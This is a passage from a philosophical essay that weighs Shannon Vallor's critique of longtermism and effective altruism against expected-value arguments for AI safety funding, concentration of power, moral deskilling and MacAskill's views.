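The burglar comparison works only if the burglar is far away. As Vallor herself reports, Bengio has warned lawmakers that people could lose control of AI within a few years. This is one expert's judgment, and others flatly disagree. In September 2026, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum published an essay in *Thinking in Public* titled "No, AI will not kill us all". She warns instead about companies that gain control without accountability.

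Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mainly on the safety side of this dispute, wants both camps to stop calling AI takeover a "long-term" problem. In 2020 the most ambitious forecast gave a median of about three decades until transformative AI, but by 2024 many estimates were under ten years. He still considers the longtermist argument valid but has lost enthusiasm for using it in public debate. He finds it "unnecessarily roundabout" to invoke people who will live thousands of years from now when his listeners and their families might be killed within years, and he thinks doing so could even suggest that there is no hurry.

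The case for spending on AI safety can work without counting future generations if catastrophe is likely enough. Greaves and MacAskill assume that a billion dollars would remove 1 per cent of the risk. On that assumption, and counting only the eight billion people now alive, spending on AI safety saves as many lives in expectation as spending on bednets when the chance of catastrophe is about 0.3 per cent. At 10 per cent, the billion saves eight million present lives in expectation, against 250,000 if spent on nets. If the money removes only a tenth as much of the risk, the break-even chance rises to about 3 per cent. These calculations assume that the catastrophe would kill everyone now alive and happen within their lifetimes. But even if a takeover were fifty years away, the near end of Vallor's range, many of today's children would still be alive, as would the "soon-to-be-born" people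 whose claims she says longtermists neglect.

### What the probability changes

If the chance of catastrophe is well above break-even, adding up the interests of present people alone also favours AI safety over bed nets, so Vallor's complaint that future people far outweigh present ones loses most of its force in that choice. A philosopher who compares claims one person at a time could still tell a small donor to buy nets, because even at a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, $4,000 spent on AI safety lowers each person's risk by only one in 250 million. A government spending a billion dollars would lower it by one in a thousand, which is harder to dismiss.

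Vallor's complaint would still bear on how much the living should give up for safety. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom calculated that for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years. Someone with a disease that AI might help to cure has reason to accept some delay, but not one anywhere near that long. However likely catastrophe is, the patient and a longtermist could agree to slow AI down now but disagree about when to speed it up again.

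If the chance is below break-even, AI safety comes out ahead of nets only when distant generations are counted. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious population figure, it still comes out ahead when the chance is one in a million, so Vallor cannot answer strong longtermism just by showing that the threat is negligible in the everyday sense. Her moral objection therefore matters most if she is right about the odds, because without it the calculation still favors giving the donor's money to AI safety.

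## Who should decide what matters for humanity's future?

To compare bednets with AI safety, someone must first settle on a population figure and a chance of catastrophe, and decide to add up lives in the first place. Vallor thinks a small group of wealthy people now makes too many such choices on everyone's behalf. Story, paraphrasing Vallor, writes that programmes like longtermism "only function to consolidate power and exacerbate inequality". The sentences that reviewers quote from the book on this subject are mostly about the technology industry, not longtermist philosophers.

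### The "natural elite"

Hudson collects Vallor's harshest descriptions of technology leaders. Vallor writes of "powerful men who see themselves as a natural elite" (p. 74) and of a "rising techno-theocracy" (p. 217). She compares technology leaders with the American settlers who took Indigenous lands and called it manifest destiny, and says that today's leaders want to overwrite human agency with an imagined superhuman intelligence (p. 218). Hudson complains that casting these leaders as villains hides some complicated issues.

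Vallor draws finer distinctions in conversation. In a 2022 podcast for the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, she said that people with naive, almost religious beliefs about the future have a "stranglehold" on the direction of innovation. But she added that many others in Silicon Valley see the world clearly and work under incentives that reward short-term gain. As a longtermist might, she complained that she had watched people who wanted technology to serve the next century, not just the next ten years, struggle to find investors.

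Her account of motives is weaker. She told Nonprofit Quarterly that the people who profit most from AI push the story of existential risk hardest. In her view, the story draws governments' attention to distant dangers and makes those who tell it seem important, because whoever builds the machine that saves or destroys humanity is "the most historically important human who ever lived". They keep their "hands on the wheel" and want the passengers to stay in their seats. This may be true of some chief executives, though someone who gains from giving a warning may still be right. It does not fit Yudkowsky, who, as Crary notes, urges the United States to halt AI research.

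### Unaccountable donors

A donor with no selfish motive might still hold too much power. In *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power*, the international relations scholar Gwilym David Blunt imagines a decent billionaire who offers you a much better standard of living if you become his slave. He promises to use his power over you only for your own good. Blunt would refuse, because a right that depends on someone else's goodwill is only a privilege. Republican political philosophers call such uncontrolled power domination, and they object to it even when the master is kind.

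Blunt's real-life example is the Gates Foundation, which has no formal connection to effective altruism. It spends roughly $5 billion a year, comparable to Australia's foreign aid. Blunt admits that it foresaw the danger of pandemics better than states did because it lacked their constraints. He would still give up some effectiveness in exchange for control. Effective altruists once lived frugally, which he thinks limited their power until arguments about effectiveness eroded the habit. His example is the £17 million grant used to buy Wytham Abbey, a manor house in Oxfordshire, as a base for the movement. He says existential risk adds to the danger because dictators often use emergencies to justify destroying the rule of law.

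The slavery example proves less than Blunt wants, because a family can turn down a bednet and the donor gains no authority over its members. The example works better where a few funders influence which dangers a whole society prepares for, because nobody can opt out of the result. AlgorithmWatch reports that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, has directed $336 million to research on aligning AI. The foundation didn't need a vote to do this, although governments now also help fund such research.

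Crary mainly objects to the economic system. She argues that effective altruists treat giving as investment, which leads them to look for measurable results within existing arrangements and overlook the injustices those arrangements produce. She also traces money from technology fortunes to research institutes. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute, which received $14 million from Elon Musk and, in 2021, $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Crary thinks such gifts buy intellectual credibility for ideas that excuse the harms done by AI companies. The example is awkward for her argument because the same institute published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

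Vallor could object to a policy that Blunt would largely accept. Suppose an elected parliament taxes the rich to protect humanity from catastrophe, then allocates the money strictly by expected-value calculation. Blunt would have little to object to, since voters can remove the parliament. Vallor would object that the citizens had given away the moral judgment itself, even if they voted to do it.

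### Why justice is not a sum

Her reason is that justice involves conflicting values that cannot be measured on a single scale, an argument the AGI leader dismissed as being "bad at math". She told Nautilus that the exchange left her with "two worldviews that don't intersect".

Her premise is about the values themselves, not only about our limited knowledge of them. Suppose a council can spend a grant either on recording a dying language or on legal advice for tenants, and neither seems better. If the two were equal in value, adding £100 to the language project would make it the better choice. Most people would say it doesn't. If they are right, the options are not equal and neither is better, and more careful measurement would not help. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and it is a standard reason to think that some values are incommensurable.

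The council still has to choose, and nothing so far shows that it should involve the public. It could toss a coin or ask a wise judge. Incommensurability only rules out relying on an expert who claims to have calculated the answer. Vallor's argument for public deliberation therefore depends largely on a further premise, which she gave Nonprofit Quarterly, that everyone has "the right to have a say in where the human family goes".

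Deliberation, as Vallor uses the term, demands more than voting. She told the Carnegie Council that many people think of democracy as "individual preferences being entered into a ledger and aggregated". That can fail when, for example, three residents rank the tenants' advice, the language archive and a new park. The first prefers them in that order. The second ranks them archive, park, advice, and the third ranks them park, advice, archive. Two of the three prefer the advice to the archive, two prefer the archive to the park, and two prefer the park to the advice, so counting produces no winner. If the residents talk, one of them may change her mind or think of a fourth option, though nothing guarantees it.

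This causes longtermists less trouble than one might expect in the choice between bednets and AI safety, because both save lives and counting lives is a natural way to compare them. Values without a common scale can also be easy to rank when the difference is large enough. A child's death is clearly worse than a scratch on a painting, and a longtermist can likewise say that extinction is worse than losing most of the things people would give up to avoid it.

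The premise matters more once people ask what kind of future to protect. There may be no common measure for comparing a galaxy of contented digital minds with a smaller world of imperfect human beings. Safety raises similar questions. When the British government announced a summit on AI safety in 2023, Vallor and her colleague Ewa Luger responded in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. The organisers wanted to keep advanced AI aligned with "our values and intentions", and Vallor and Luger asked which technical expert could say whose values those were. They also asked whether readers would trade justice or democracy for safety, a question people cannot settle by estimating the risk.

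Deliberation is also incomplete, however, because people who will be born in 2300 can't take part. The living may well favour themselves, and longtermists add up future lives partly so that someone takes those lives into account. Vallor can ask citizens to care about their descendants, but her approach then depends on their doing so.

### Losing the habit of judgment

Moral deskilling can start with small decisions. Vallor gave Nonprofit Quarterly the example of an email program that drafts her replies. If she reads a draft and presses "send", she never asks herself whether the answer is honest or kind. If she does this every day, she gets little practice at telling the truth to a particular person. Johnson compares this to how map apps have eroded our sense of direction. He also mentions software that judges in Britain often rely on to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend.

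Vallor extends the argument to politics. Graeff's *The AI Mirror book review* explains Vallor's idea of a "space of moral reasons", which includes both private reflection and the public places where people exchange and assess reasons. Machine-learning models can reach a conclusion without entering that space. If people come to accept such conclusions as neutral, they lose practice in governing themselves. Vallor warns that "when we can no longer know ourselves, we can no longer govern ourselves" (p. 139).

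Handing a decision to human experts can have the same effect. A donor who follows a published ranking of charities gets less practice in weighing causes, but a patient who trusts her surgeon loses nothing she ought to have kept. Vallor and Luger accept that governments need a great deal of technical expertise, but they think it is too narrow. They cite seatbelts that engineers designed around the average male body, and pulse oximeters that failed on darker skin during the COVID pandemic. They want specialists in law, ethics, design and the arts to work alongside the engineers. This would catch more mistakes, but it would not give the public any more say.

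The evidence for moral deskilling is thin so far. The map app is an analogy, and a loss of judgment is much harder to measure than getting lost. Story is more hopeful about people's ability to adapt. Photographs of fairies at Cottingley fooled Arthur Conan Doyle, and people have since learned how far to trust a photograph. That is a good reply to the fear that people will go on mistaking chatbots for minds, but a weaker reply to the worry about deskilling. A driver who knows exactly what a map app is can still be lost without it.

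### The bootstrapping problem

Vallor's alternative is practical wisdom, which takes more than skill at handling uncertainty. She told the Carnegie Council that a vicious person can be very good at weighing trade-offs and make all of them in his own favour. She also wants to change what people admire. Aristotle wanted to deny citizenship to skilled craftsmen because their work served other people's needs, and she thinks ethics has undervalued service ever since. Engineers prize speed and scale while roads and bridges crumble. The reviewer in Comment quotes her wish to "valorize the virtues of restoration and repair" at least as much as creation.

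This runs into what she calls the bootstrapping problem, named after the impossible task of lifting yourself by your own bootstraps. Climate change and other dangers will demand more of people collectively than they can now manage, so they must become wiser and more caring. But people learn virtues by practising them, and people who lack those virtues build the institutions and tools that shape this practice. For example, a company that rewards efficiency above all will tend to hire efficient people and turn them into managers who reward efficiency.

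She answers that people have done this before, a little at a time. New parents rarely know what they are doing, yet with practice and help from family and friends they become more patient. Societies can change in the same way. She told Nonprofit Quarterly that five hundred years ago it was unthinkable that groups of people would work to protect strangers on the other side of the planet. The example shows that moral progress is possible, but it took centuries, and she doesn't think there is that much time to address climate change. Effective altruists would also choose this example, since Singer began with concern for distant strangers and longtermists see concern for distant generations as the next step.

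Several sympathetic readers wish Vallor had said more about how to put her ideas into practice. Comment's reviewer admires much of the book but finds its proposals "frustratingly vague". Vallor accepts AI systems as long as their goals are open to challenge, their risks "justly distributed" and their environmental footprint "justifiable". The reviewer asks what would count as "justly distributed" or "justifiable", and compares this to saying that a war is just if it doesn't kill anyone. Smith and Bakiner also find little guidance on how to govern AI, though they warn against asking too much of one book.

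Vallor gives more specific advice in the interview with Nonprofit Quarterly. An organisation thinking of using AI should first ask whether AI suits the problem and whether the benefits justify the harm to the climate. It should then find out whom the system could hurt, involve those people in the design from the start, and make someone responsible at every stage. A charity for disabled people that followed this advice would discuss the risk of false answers with its clients before building a chatbot, and might decide not to build one. Vallor also suggests using AI to detect political corruption.

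None of this shows how a government should divide a budget between AI safety and flood defences. Vallor could reply that citizens should decide this through discussion, not by a formula. But they would want to know how likely each disaster is and how many people it would kill. A longtermist could offer the expected-value calculation as evidence for their discussion, and it is hard to see why Vallor should object to that use of it.

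### Ord's prudent humanity and MacAskill's open future

Longtermists can also argue from virtue. In *The Precipice*, Ord treats humanity as if it were one person with a very long life ahead, and finds it lacking in prudence and patience, rather like an adolescent who risks decades of life for a thrill. Vallor can't object that only individuals have virtues, because she told the Carnegie Council that an ethics of individual character "doesn't cut it" when problems affect the entire planet.

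Vallor and Ord differ over when people should deliberate. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then choose its ultimate future in a "long reflection". He has a strong reason, since humanity can't reflect if it is extinct. But if Vallor is right about deskilling, people who leave moral judgment to experts and machines until the danger has passed may no longer be good at making those judgments themselves. Somebody also has to decide in the meantime what prudence requires and when humanity is safe enough to begin the reflection.

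MacAskill starts from moral uncertainty. In February 2026 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that nobody knows enough about the best possible future to aim directly for it. He would aim for "viatopia", a state of society from which people can steer towards something good and correct their mistakes. He greatly fears that one set of values will become permanent. In a passage of *What We Owe the Future* quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, he says that writing gave ideas influence for thousands of years and that AI could give them influence for millions. The post objects that he neglects how existing values shape technology. Vallor would agree. She describes AI as "literally built to conserve the patterns of the past" (p. 57), so for her AI is already making existing values harder to change.

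Someone who is morally uncertain thinks there may be a correct answer she hasn't found, whereas Vallor thinks some values are incommensurable, so that some conflicts between them have no correct answer. MacAskill has moved some way towards valuing plurality. On his new "saturation view", each further life of the same kind adds less value, so the best future contains a rich variety of lives. But variety on this view is still something that makes one future better than another, and a philosopher can still rank them.

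His view of power sounds much closer to Vallor's. He told Wiblin that a few people at a handful of AI companies now decide the character of models that millions consult about politics and their private lives. He is "very pro distribution of power" and thinks that any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflection. He also says that many people who worry about existential risk favour "quite intense concentration of power", because many different groups might be able to build a dangerous AI or a bioweapon and one strong authority could stop them. His account, as a founder of the movement, supports Vallor's suspicion about some of these people.

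MacAskill's remedies show how hard it is to avoid concentrating power. He has explored a plan for a coalition of mostly democratic countries to build superintelligence together, because five countries are unlikely all to become authoritarian. If each had a one-in-five chance of doing so, and the chances were independent, the chance of all five becoming authoritarian would be 1 in 3,125. The real risk would be higher, since one country's slide can encourage the next. Some readers called the plan dystopian, and MacAskill admits a "huge tension" with his own views. The delegates to the American Constitutional Convention, his model for viatopia, did agree on a process instead of a final outcome, but they were 55 men who met in secret, in a country that held hundreds of thousands of people in slavery.

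He would like AI models to help users reflect on their values and consider other people. He also expects people to hand over more and more of their decisions to AI. This is the loss Vallor fears, and in her view better-behaved machines would not prevent it.

### Too close to the companies

MacAskill gives longtermist reasons for spreading power widely, which counters the claim that longtermism must lead to rule by an elite. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* he asks the movement to work on the concentration of power. His argument does not address criticism of who holds power within the movement and where its money comes from. Blunt reports that Carla Zoe Cremer proposed that effective altruist organisations protect whistleblowers, introduce internal checks and balances and become more democratic, and that they had not adopted these measures when he wrote.

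Connor Williams (2026) sharpens that charge in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that the movement has become too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead. In the same magazine, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. His warning closely resembles Vallor's fear (p. 155) that billionaires prefer digital minds to imperfect people, and it comes from someone who takes the danger from AI seriously.

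Much of the movement's future money may come from one of these companies, the AI developer Anthropic. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expected billions of dollars to flow to effective altruism once Anthropic sold shares to the public. Torres calls the movement a cult, so this is not a neutral forecast. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) adds that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. MacAskill told Wiblin that effective giving had grown by 40 to 50 per cent in a year, to about $1.8 billion, but that total doesn't show how much stayed inside the movement.

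If donors' wealth consists of shares in an AI company, their charities have more to spend when the company does well and less if a government stops it from building larger models. The donors can still sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, but the incentive inclines them to prefer making AI safer as companies build it over not building it. Such a charity could show that it accepts Vallor's point by letting people with no stake in the industry help decide what it funds, including campaigns to halt the AI development that pays for its grants.
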